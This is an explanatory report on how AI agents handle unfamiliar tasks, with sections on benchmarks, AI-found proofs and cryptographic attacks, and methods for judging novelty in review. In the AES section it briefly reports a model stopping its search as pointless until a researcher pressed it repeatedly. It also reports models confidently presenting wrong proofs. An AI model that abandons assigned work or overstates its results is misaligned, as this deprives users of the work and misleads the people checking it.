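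*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch test, InnovationEval, in which agents had to discover a machine-learning technique that was new to them. The researchers compared the result with a training method from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is a poor result, but it covers only one comparison method, and the agents did not attempt a matching task with a familiar solution.

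Epoch compared an agent's performance in a familiar video game and its newer sequel. Slay the Spire came out nearly a decade ago, so models' training data contains a lot about it, while the sequel appeared only in 2026. At the hardest settings, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the old game and 35% in the new one. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players win an estimated 85% of runs in the old game and about 95% in the new one. Even so, the agent came closer to the human rate in the less familiar game, so any loss from novelty must have been small compared with its other difficulties.

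### Developers who know their code

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR ran a randomized trial to address the problem of selection. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from repositories they worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, so they could not reserve it for tasks where they expected it to help. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save time.

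On average, these developers had worked on their repository for five years, more than half of its existence, and had contributed 1,500 changes. The slowdown was greater on tasks where they reported more experience. A developer who already knows which file to edit gains little from an agent's search and still has to read and correct what it writes.

The AI had probably seen much of the same code in training, though METR did not measure this. The repositories averaged 23,000 stars and 1.1 million lines, and they had been public for years. The AI may still have lacked what the developers had learned from years of reviewing each other's changes. The trial measured time, so it does not show how novelty affects errors, but it suggests that an agent's usefulness depends on how familiar the person is with the code, separately from how familiar the model is.

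The slowdown is out of date as a measure of current tools. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. However, these were test tasks rather than part of anyone's daily work.

Selection bias became a problem when METR repeated its trial with newer tools. Some developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, because random assignment might have required them to. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the remaining ones would understate the time it saved.

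### What a better log could reveal

Organisations could learn much more from their records if someone rated each task's novelty before the agent started. People are likely to remember a failed task as more unusual than it seemed at the time. The log would need separate entries for expected difficulty and for any information missing from the request, because both tend to accompany novelty. A reviewer who doesn't know the rating could then judge the result, and the organisation could check for reverts and bugs a few months later.

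It would also have to include some of the tasks that people prefer to keep. The imaginary team that delegates only the simplest fifth of its unfamiliar tasks could let chance pick one in ten of the others for the agent. With 1,000 unfamiliar tasks a year, it would delegate 200 as before and 80 more at random. If the agent solved 80% of the simple tasks and 42.5% of the random ones, the team could estimate its success rate over all unfamiliar tasks as

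0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 42.5% = 50%

The margin of error would be about 9 points, small enough to detect the 30-point difference from the familiar repository, which the team's ordinary log did not show at all. But each year the team would have to give the agent 80 tasks that somebody expected it to get wrong, and a person would have to check all of them and redo roughly 46.

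## Success on problems with no known solution

A log of delegated work can show that an agent fails more often on unfamiliar tasks. Some researchers make the stronger claim that language models cannot do certain kinds of new task at all. Previously unsolved problems are the best test of this claim, because no training data can contain the answer.

### The novelty horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) argue in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* that a language model cannot produce valid scientific data beyond a certain boundary. A task lies beyond this boundary if it requires extrapolation outside the "convex hull" of the training data, causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations don't contain, or information from after the training data ends. They consider the boundary inherent in the autoregressive design, and therefore impossible to move with better prompting. A larger model of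 the same design would presumably face it too.

Kimuya and colleagues tested a language model on one electrical circuit, a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. The model wrote a script to generate measurements, first from the basic voltages and currents alone and then from the full procedure, including the circuit diagram and the parts used. They compared both sets of data with real measurements. In a real circuit, separate sensors measure voltage and current, so small errors keep the readings from matching Ohm's law exactly. The mismatch was about 0.006 ohms in the real data and practically zero in the generated data. The voltages generated from the full procedure also all stayed below 0.3 volts, too low for the diodes to begin limiting them.

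These faults would mislead a scientist who used such data. But the task was to invent measurements, which nobody can do reliably without the circuit, although an expert could have written a more realistic simulation. The circuit also meets all three conditions, according to Kimuya and colleagues, so the failure can't show that any one of them is enough on its own.

The first condition would probably rule out far too much. The convex hull of a set of points on a page is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each described by 2,000 independent numbers. A new example from the same source has a 99.8% chance (999 ÷ 1,001) of falling between the lowest and highest training values on any one number. To lie inside the hull, it must do so on all 2,000, and the chance of that is about 2%. Nearly every ordinary new example would therefore count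 as extrapolation, including many that models handle well. The numbers that describe real text are not independent, so this is only an illustration.

The third condition is false if it includes information the agent can get while working. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of 110 repository tasks that were newer than its training data, because it could read the new code. If the condition covers only information the agent cannot get, it is trivial, because a person in the same position would also fail.

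### Puzzles that nobody could prepare for

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposes a more useful way to test for novelty. A developer can raise a system's score on almost any known task by giving it more practice or building in more knowledge, so a high score may reflect only that preparation. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much it has practised. Measuring it requires tasks that neither the system nor its developers could have prepared for.

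ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, applies this idea to agents. It consists of small grid games with no instructions. The agent must find out by experiment what its actions do and what counts as winning, and it scores less if it needs many more actions than people did. At launch, people could solve all the games, while frontier models scored under 1%.

By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup, according to results collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models. The March scores were therefore not a permanent limit. With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100%. Changing the software around the model added about 30 points, so the novelty of the games alone can't explain why Astra had missed those points.

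It is harder to say how new the games still were in November. The foundation keeps the games it uses for official scores private, but it has published others of the same kind, and developers can build thousands more for practice. Google's Gemini 3 had evidently learned the format of the foundation's earlier puzzles, which show coloured grids as tables of numbers. At the end of 2025, the foundation reported that the model used the right colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither colours nor the name of the test.

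Practice of this kind can help a great deal with similar tasks but very little with tasks from a different source, as Singh and colleagues found when they trained a small model on changed environments. The November ARC-AGI-3 results therefore show that agents can solve individual games they have never seen, but the results are weaker evidence about whether agents can solve kinds of puzzle that no developer has thought of yet. Scores at the launch of each new format are more informative about that.

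### A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

Practice on similar puzzles can't fully prepare a model for a famous open problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even for someone who will accept a poor approximation.

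The conjecture concerns networks of points in which each point needs a colour and each link has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If all the rules can hold together, the problem is easy, because one can try each colour for the first point and follow the links. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, even distinguishing a network where 99% of the rules can hold from one where at most 1% can is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge range of other problems.

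*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. Proofs in this area often encode each possible answer as a long string, so that checking a few positions can show whether the string is valid. Moshkovitz wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a complicated recursive construction, and that the code was neither of the two she named as familiar. The strategy of using a code with a test was already known, but this code was new to one of the people best placed to recognise it. Moshkovitz also complained that the paper cites a lot of earlier work without explaining why it applies.

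She made this judgement on the first evening, about a paper she found impossible to read without help from AI. Specialists may still recognise more of the construction. Quanta Magazine reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when rumours of the AI proof spread, so the field was already making progress.

The proof comes with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This settles whether the argument is correct, even though Aaronson wrote the next day that almost nobody had yet understood any of the released proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, but the Unique Games proof may have needed far more. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just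 posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

Another result in the release shows that models can do more than repeat the prevailing view. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its data if it had access to the right table of ordinary yes-or-no answers. The model proved that it could. Aaronson says most experts expected the opposite.

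More famous problems followed in November. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which researchers have regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. The two proofs give different minimum circuit sizes, so the models probably found different arguments (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

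### The attack on HAWK

The second case is better documented, and less of the solution was new. HAWK is a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which are used to check that a message comes from its stated sender. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how agents running Claude Mythos Preview found a way to weaken HAWK substantially.

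HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Roughly, the public key describes the lattice in a disguised form, and an attacker who can undo the disguise gets the private key. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but had not shown whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that an attacker could find. The agents found one and used it to speed up a search for the key.

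For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical. Doubling the key size would restore the original security but reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction.

*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, argues that the attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics and attributes the success to a more thorough application of well-known tools. The symmetry was new, but the method for turning a symmetry into an attack was already in the literature, and the agents had access to published papers.

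The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. Several agents worked in parallel. One wrongly rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. If Anthropic had used only the first agent, it might well have concluded that there was nothing to find.

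The result was easy to check because the attack is working code. HAWK's designers had published a deliberately weakened version as a challenge, and the code recovers that version's key in a few hours. Anthropic also sent the attack to the designers before publication. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) acknowledges the weakness.

The same model improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. One stage of the known attack tries 256 values. The model found a calculation that gives the same result for all of them, which made the whole attack 200 to 800 times faster. Nobody can run the attack, because it needs 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages. The model found the improvement in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was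 correct.

In its first runs on AES, the model stopped and wrote that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. It continued only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. Its training data must contain a great deal about how well AES has resisted attack, and this may have led it to stop searching, although Anthropic did not test this explanation.

### What was still familiar

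None of these solutions could have been in the training data, so the lack of a known solution does not always prevent agents from finding one. This fits the theory of domain adaptation, in which errors far from the training data can be large but don't have to be. A defender of the novelty horizon could reply that the successes came from agents with tools, not from purely autoregressive models. That reply may save the novelty horizon as a theory, but the theory would then no longer apply to agents.

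Open problems in mathematics are new only in that they have no known solution. Their subject matter is very familiar to models, which have been trained on an enormous number of papers and textbooks. According to OpenAI, the key ingredients in its solution to a geometry problem about distances between points came from algebraic number theory, an established field. An agent might find such a connection and still call a function that doesn't exist in a company's own framework. Success on open mathematical problems is therefore poor evidence of how well agents handle unfamiliar libraries or environments.

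Good answers to the open problems that AI agents have solved are easier to recognise than good answers in most work. A proof checker, or a test of whether an attack works, can rule out bad ideas without risk to anyone. A research plan has no such check, which may help explain why Epoch AI found models reusing existing ideas on its own research tasks.

### From a solved problem to an error rate

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of proving a theorem in one attempt. If its attempts are independent and a checker can recognise a correct proof, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is

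1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The same agent is wrong 98% of the time if it gets one attempt and nobody checks the answer. Repeated attempts share the model's weaknesses, so repetition usually helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, but an agent can solve a problem and still have a very high error rate per attempt.

The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on how good the checker is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of them but also 8.5% of the wrong ones, the rate Datacurve found for the tests in SWE-Bench Pro. It would accept about 83 wrong answers, so only 19% of the accepted answers would be right. If it accepted just one wrong answer in 1,000, 95% would be right.

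Near-perfect checking can take a lot of work, even in mathematics. The proof about distances was 18 pages long, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. Someone also has to check that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians care about.

Mistakes are more common where this kind of checking is missing. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. The three withdrawals reflect only the faults found within a day, so three out of 722 is not an error rate. Some of the other results also had no Lean proof at the time.

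First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from early 2026, comes closer to measuring unchecked work. The people who wrote the problems had already solved them, but the problems were meant to be new to the models. According to the technology news site The Sociable, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently gave proofs for all ten, but experts who reviewed them found only two correct. Current models would probably do much better. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a separate set of answers from an internal model, but for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts, so the answers don't show how often a single attempt succeeds.

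Companies also have reason to announce their successes. OpenAI's figure of 372 counts the problems on which it claimed progress, though it also published statistics on how many it attempted. Anthropic says its two cryptographic attacks are the strongest it has found, and that work on several other algorithms brought improvements of less than a factor of ten. The claim that a problem was open can also be wrong. Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians for 80 Years* reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive credited GPT-5 with solving ten open problems, when the model had found existing solutions in the literature.

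A fixed list of problems avoids most of this selection. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) contains 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Only a complete proof or disproof in Lean counts.

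By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. The list includes solutions from outside Epoch AI and from its own less systematic attempts, so this figure is not any model's success rate. Within a single attempt, the agent can use Lean to keep testing and repairing its proof until the time or money runs out, so its score will tend to exceed the share of its first drafts that were correct.

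## How a reviewer can judge how new a task is

A reviewer knows that the solution to an open problem is new, but has to estimate how new an ordinary task was to the agent. Intuition is a poor guide. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance. A better approach is to look for novelty signs, which are observable features that tend to accompany an unfamiliar task.

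A sign helps only if it is more common in failures than in successes. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5. AUROC measures how well a sign predicts failure, so a sign of difficulty can score well even if it has little to do with novelty.

### Signs before the work starts

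The release date of each library version in the project is the easiest sign to check. A version released after the model's knowledge cut-off, or shortly before it, is probably new to the model.

Dates can mislead a reviewer, though. A new Django issue may concern code that has long been in the model's training data, while a company's ten-year-old framework may never have been public. An agent trained mostly on newer code may also make mistakes with old versions of a library. In a project that still uses pandas 1.3, for example, it may call `DataFrame.map`, which pandas only added in version 2.1.

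Another sign is how much public code, documentation and discussion mentions the library. The best evidence comes from the cloud functions, where 94% of GPT-4o's calls to common functions were valid, compared with 39% of its calls to rare ones. The reviewer should count uses of the particular functions that the task needs, because even a famous library can have functions that few people use. A code search gives a rough count, but a search for a private library with a name like `orders` will match thousands of unrelated files. An agent that can experiment may also succeed with tools that have little public coverage, as GPT-5.4 did when it solved nearly every problem in four obscure languages.

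The reviewer can also test the model's knowledge with closed-book questions. In a new session without files or web access, the reviewer asks for the arguments, default values and error messages of a few functions that the task needs, and compares the answers with the documentation. Default values make better questions than names, because a model could guess from the name that `delete_blobs` deletes blobs, but not what its default timeout is. The reviewer can also ask about a function that doesn't exist. If the model describes it confidently, it may be guessing about the others too.

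Correct answers show that the model knows at least some version of the interface, but not that the agent can use it well. For example, one small model trained only on a project's source code solved just 0.5% of the tasks on that project. Wrong answers are a reason to give the agent documentation and to check afterwards that it used the documentation.

Asking the model how well it knows a library takes less work but is less reliable. In the cloud experiment, GPT-4o's uncertainty about function names helped identify the rare functions, but that uncertainty came from token probabilities, and a model's description of its own knowledge may be less accurate. Zhou and colleagues also cite a study of more than 100 tasks in which a separately trained predictor did better than the models' own confidence. The reviewer should give little weight to a model's claim that it knows a library, because believing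 a false claim can let an error through. Believing a model when it says it doesn't know a library adds little more work than a documentation lookup.

The agent's past results on similar tasks are probably the best sign available before the work starts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analysed collections of runs in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly. In one collection, which covered 17 models and 134 tasks, a model's failure rate in its other attempts at a task predicted the result of a further attempt with a score of 0.89.

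Few reviewers have earlier attempts at the same task, but another agent's results may help. Two models that each attempted 500 SWE-bench tasks had similar success rates on most of them, with a correlation of 0.86. If nobody has attempted the task, the reviewer has to judge it by its resemblance to other tasks, and the usefulness of that comparison depends heavily on how the task is described. In two large collections of coding runs, a simple predictor that used the words of the issue and the name of the repository scored only about 0.6. A more elaborate predictor cited by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored 0.79 from the issue text alone and 0.84 with other features of the task. In the one of the two collections that covered 17 models, a predictor that used the subject area and the benchmark makers' difficulty rating scored 0.83. A team that logs its agent's tasks should therefore record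 each task's repository and how hard an expert expected the task to be.

Past results can mislead if the team logged every merged change as correct or delegated only its easiest tasks. A new model or scaffold also makes the old record less relevant.

### Rating how unusual a task is

A person or a model can also rate how unusual a task looks. Zhou and colleagues' evaluation system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), includes a scale for this called atypicality. Questions that appear word for word in many places, such as "What is 2 + 2?", get a 0. A sum of two numbers with 16 and 17 digits gets a 3, because sums are common but this particular one is rare. A logic puzzle about five people who each always lie or always tell the truth gets a 4. The top level, 5 or more, is for tasks that don't closely resemble any others, such as designing 20 Formula 1 circuits in the shapes of constellations.

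GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on this scale and the 17 others. On a sample, its ratings closely matched the consensus of five people. Zhou and colleagues added a measure of how hard each answer is to guess. They then trained a simple program for each of 15 models to predict from the ratings which questions the model would answer correctly. The table shows the average scores, weighted toward the more accurate models.

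| Ratings used | Same kinds of question as in training | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Only atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| All except those three | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Atypicality, volume and guessability predict success moderately well on their own, but leaving them out lowers the scores by only 0.01 to 0.02. Zhou and colleagues ranked 19 ratings by how much each contributed, and atypicality came tenth. The most useful rating measured how much a question requires someone to recognise the limits of their own knowledge.

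Atypicality probably adds so little because it overlaps with the other ratings. Unusual questions also tended to get high ratings for reasoning or knowledge. A reviewer who has judged a task's difficulty carefully may therefore learn little from also rating how unusual it is. However, a single difficulty rating works less well than the full set. Simpler schemes, including one that just asked GPT-4o how difficult each question was, scored 0.77 at most.

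The evidence for agents is indirect. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* points out that the first version of ADeLe uses only text questions, without tools, and contains nothing rated above level 5. The three scales also worked less well for the strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, scoring 0.60 on new benchmarks compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o. The atypicality scale measures how unusual a question is in public sources, not what a particular model has learned. A routine bug in a private framework might get a low atypicality rating if its description resembles a common Django problem.

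### Signs in the record of the work

Once the agent has finished, its log provides more signs. One is unusually long exploration, which accounted for most of the extra actions when Chen and colleagues disguised repositories. A reviewer can count the agent's exploratory actions before its first edit and compare that with the same agent's usual number on tasks of similar size.

A reviewer has to compare a run's length with other runs by the same agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a run of 40 actions would be unusual for GPT-5.4-mini but normal for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study of 9,374 coding runs in which an agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. The pattern often reversed when the study compared different agents on the same task. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues held both the agent and the task fixed, length in the first ten turns predicted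 almost nothing (a score of 0.50).

A long search therefore suggests that the task was new or difficult, but not that the patch is wrong. In unfamiliar code, a short search may be more worrying, because agents in the Alibaba logs that missed a requirement had often never opened a file they needed. Someone who knows the system could list the files they would have read and compare that list with the log.

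Failed imports and missing-attribute errors show that the agent expected something that wasn't there. Sometimes the package is real and just wasn't installed, which isn't evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge. But if the package never existed, or the function was removed in an earlier version, the model's knowledge of that library is wrong or out of date. Even if the agent corrected that call, the reviewer should check its other calls to the library, particularly for default values and options that can be wrong without causing an error.

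Repeating a method that has already failed is a worse sign than the first failure. Singh and colleagues found that agents that adapted poorly to the changed environments repeated failed approaches more often and also stopped early. The reviewer can find the last unexpected result before the agent finished and check whether anything later in the log explains it.

Running the agent several times and comparing the results gives another sign. If the agent solves a task with probability q, the chance that r independent runs include both a success and a failure is

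1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ

The chance that three runs disagree is 75% for a task that the agent solves half the time, and 27% for one that it solves either 90% or 10% of the time. Disagreement is therefore good evidence that the agent is unreliable on a task, but agreement can mean that it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. In one of the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, two models attempted 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times each. One had mixed results on 41% of the tasks and the other on 35%.

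A reviewer usually doesn't know which runs succeeded, but can run the patches on the same inputs and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ where the request allows only one answer, at least one patch is wrong. Matching outputs are weaker evidence that the patches are right, because runs of the same model can repeat the same mistake. For example, some invented packages appeared in every repetition.

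### Surprising code

A language model can also score the code itself by how predictable it is. The surprisal of a token is

surprisal = −log₂ P(token | preceding code)

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray and colleagues (2016) applied this measure to about 8,300 bug fixes in ten Java projects. Lines with bugs were more surprising on average than other lines, and became less surprising once developers had fixed them. Inspecting the most surprising lines found about as many bugs for the same effort as using some standard bug-finding tools.

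People wrote that code, and the language model was much simpler than today's. Surprisal could easily mislead a reviewer judging an agent's patch. If the agent wrongly writes Django-style code in a company's own framework, that code will be very predictable to a model trained on Django. Scoring the patch with the company's own files as context might reveal the mismatch, since a Django-style line would then be less predictable.

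A reviewer could use the surprisal of the existing repository as a rough sign of how familiar its names and style are to the model, but this measure has the same weaknesses as the likelihood tests for contamination. For most commercial models, the reviewer would also have to calculate it with an open model that has different training data.

### When a familiar task has one changed assumption

None of the signs a reviewer can check beforehand would reveal the changes that Singh and colleagues made to their environments. The instruction stayed the same, the libraries were usually just as well known, and the task resembled ones the agent had solved before.

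Signs of such a change can appear only after the agent starts work, and they may be as subtle as a search that returns no matches. Agents did much better when they knew about the change in advance, so a team should mention anything unusual about its systems in the request. To catch changes that nobody knows about, the agent can start by testing the assumptions behind the usual method. It can check that it can write to the working folder, that the installed versions are the ones it expects, and that the tests load the copy of the code it is editing. It can also try its method on a known case. For example, before counting errors in log files, it can search for an error it has already seen in one of them.

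### Ranking tasks and judging runs

A high score for a predictor can hide an important weakness. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of two Django tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that never looks at the runs could score well here by giving each run its task's failure rate, 10% or 90%.

Ten of the 20 runs failed and ten succeeded, which makes 100 pairs of a failure and a success. The predictor ranks 81 of these pairs correctly and one incorrectly. The other 18 are ties, because both runs are of the same task and the predictor gives them the same number. With ties counted as half, its score is 0.90. Within either task, its score is 0.50, no better than guessing.

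The problem is much greater in a full benchmark. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call each combination of a model and a task a unit. In the collections they examined, more than 99.93% of the pairs behind the overall score compared runs from different units. The overall score is

overall score = w × score within units + (1 − w) × score across units

Here w, the share of pairs that come from the same unit, was at most 0.00068. If a predictor went from guessing on those pairs to getting them all right, its overall score would rise by only about 0.0003. A published score of 0.9 may therefore come from a predictor that can tell difficult tasks from easy ones but can't tell a good run from a bad one.

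Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that predictors did poorly when tested within units. On runs by older Llama 3 models, the predictors' score rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after 20, but on a large collection of runs by a stronger model it stayed at about 0.50. A reviewer has the complete log, which helps a little. Predictors given complete logs scored 0.59 on the collection with 17 models and 0.66 on the repeated SWE-bench runs.

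Failures also seem harder to recognise in stronger models. Within tasks, the score was 0.83 for the weakest of the 17 models, but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The figures for single models are uncertain because the whole collection had only about 1,000 pairs of runs to compare. The predictors relied on features such as length, error words and repetition, so a person who understands the code may notice much more.

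When computing was limited, ranking tasks helped more than judging runs. With a budget of 2 million tokens, a method that chose tasks by their estimated chance of success and token use solved 162 of them, compared with 53 for a method that gave every task a turn. Stopping runs that looked likely to fail brought no improvement. The early monitors had within-task scores of 0.50 to 0.55, and stopping runs would have needed roughly 0.84 to 0.93 to be worthwhile. These results concern computing budgets, but review time is also limited. Novelty signs can help a team decide which tasks need careful review, but a reviewer choosing between two patches for the same task has to compare the patches themselves.

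### How older fields score novelty

Some fields had to allow for unfamiliar situations long before AI agents existed. J. C. Williams introduced HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, in 1986 to estimate how often people make mistakes in safety-critical work. An assessor starts with a basic error rate for the type of task and adjusts it for each condition that makes errors more likely:

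error rate = basic rate × [(m − 1) × p + 1]

The number m is the largest multiplier that HEART allows for the condition, and p is the assessor's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the condition applies. For a new or rare situation that could be important, m is 17, the highest value in the original list. If the basic rate is 0.3% and the assessor sets p at 0.25, the multiplier is 5 and the estimate is 1.5%. With p at 1, the estimate is 5.1%.

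The figure of 17 is for people, and there is no reason to expect the same value for agents. The result also depends heavily on p: choosing 0.5 instead of 0.25 raises the multiplier from 5 to 9. The method is still useful for agents because it starts with the error rate for that kind of task and then adjusts for novelty. HEART also treats an operator's inexperience as a separate condition, with a multiplier of only 3. A reviewer can similarly distinguish a model's limited knowledge of a library from an environment that behaves unexpectedly.

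Auditors use judgement instead of a multiplier. The 2019 revision of the international auditing standard ISA 315 lists change as one of five inherent risk factors, along with complexity, subjectivity, uncertainty, and susceptibility to misstatement because of management bias or fraud. For example, a company that has just replaced its accounting software may be more likely to make mistakes in its accounts, even if the new software is simple. This distinction between change and complexity is similar to the one between a task's novelty and its difficulty.

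Before auditors consider a company's own controls, they assess inherent risk, which covers how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be. A reviewer of an agent's work could similarly judge how new the task is before looking at the test results. Otherwise, seeing that the tests passed could lead the reviewer to underestimate the novelty, particularly if the agent wrote the tests.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei et al., 2013) used 14 measures of each code change in 11 software projects to predict which changes would introduce defects. Some measured the developer's experience: how many changes they had made before, how recent those were, and how many were in the same part of the system. The resulting predictor identified 64% of the changes that introduced defects. Using it, reviewers could have found 35% of those changes with 20% of the effort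 needed to inspect every change.

*Ownership, Experience and Defects* (Rahman and Devanbu, 2011) found that a developer's experience with the particular file mattered more than general experience. Similarly, an agent's results in the task's repository may be more informative than its results elsewhere. But unlike a developer, a model usually doesn't learn from each change, so a long record of success doesn't mean the agent has become more familiar with the code.

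### How much extra review a sign justifies

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and fails 20. One sign of novelty appears in 60% of the failures and 30% of the successes. All figures in this example are invented.

| | Failures | Successes | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 12 | 24 | 36 | 33% |
| Sign absent | 8 | 56 | 64 | 12.5% |

The sign's score is 0.65, slightly below the 0.70 that atypicality, volume and guessability reached on new tasks. The flagged tasks fail 2.7 times as often as the others. If the team can review only 36 tasks, reviewing the flagged ones would cover 12 failures, while a random 36 would cover about seven. But two thirds of the flagged tasks are fine, and if the team skipped the unflagged tasks, it would miss eight failures, 40% of the total.

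Suppose a short check takes 10 minutes and finds half of all failures, while a thorough one takes an hour and finds 90%. Every task gets at least the short check. Upgrading the 36 flagged tasks to a thorough check takes another 30 hours and finds 4.8 more failures, or about one every 6 hours. Upgrading the other 64 takes about 53 hours and finds 3.2 more, or about one every 17 hours.

A sign like this one changes how thoroughly a reviewer should check a task only when an undetected failure would do moderate damage. If a failure would take 3 hours to repair, a short check is enough for every task. If it would take 10 hours, only the flagged tasks deserve a thorough check. If it would take 100 hours, as a mistake in a payment system might, every task deserves a thorough check.

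Several signs together can justify more than one sign alone. Before the reviewer looks at any sign, the odds of failure are 1 to 4 (20 to 80). The sign is twice as common in failures as in successes, so finding it doubles the odds to 1 to 2, which is the 33% in the table. A second sign of the same strength would double them again, to even odds, if it were independent of the first, but novelty signs often aren't. For example, a library that came out last month will also have a small public footprint, and the model will do badly on closed-book questions about it. These three signs share one cause, so the reviewer shouldn't count them separately.

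A team can use its own log to estimate how strong a sign is, but 100 tasks are barely enough. With that many, the 21-point difference between flagged and unflagged tasks has a margin of error of about 17 points. With 400 tasks, the margin would be about 9 points.

### A checklist

Each kind of novelty has its own signs and needs its own checks.

| What is new | Signs | What to check |
|---|---|---|
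| The task | The request dates from after the cut-off, and the log contains nothing similar | Whether the result does what this request asks, and not what a similar, better-known one would |
| The code | The repository is private or obscure, and the agent searched for unusually long or hardly at all | Whether the agent opened the files it needed and connected its new code to the rest of the system |
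| The components | A library is recent, rare or very old, closed-book answers are wrong, or imports fail | Default values, options and rarely used functions, using the documentation for the installed version |
| The environment | Usually none beforehand, then unexplained errors, empty results or repeated commands | Permissions, file locations, text encodings and which copy of the code the tests load |
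| The solution | Specialists know of no method, or repeated runs give conflicting answers | The result itself, with a proof checker or an independent test if there is one, and otherwise with a specialist |
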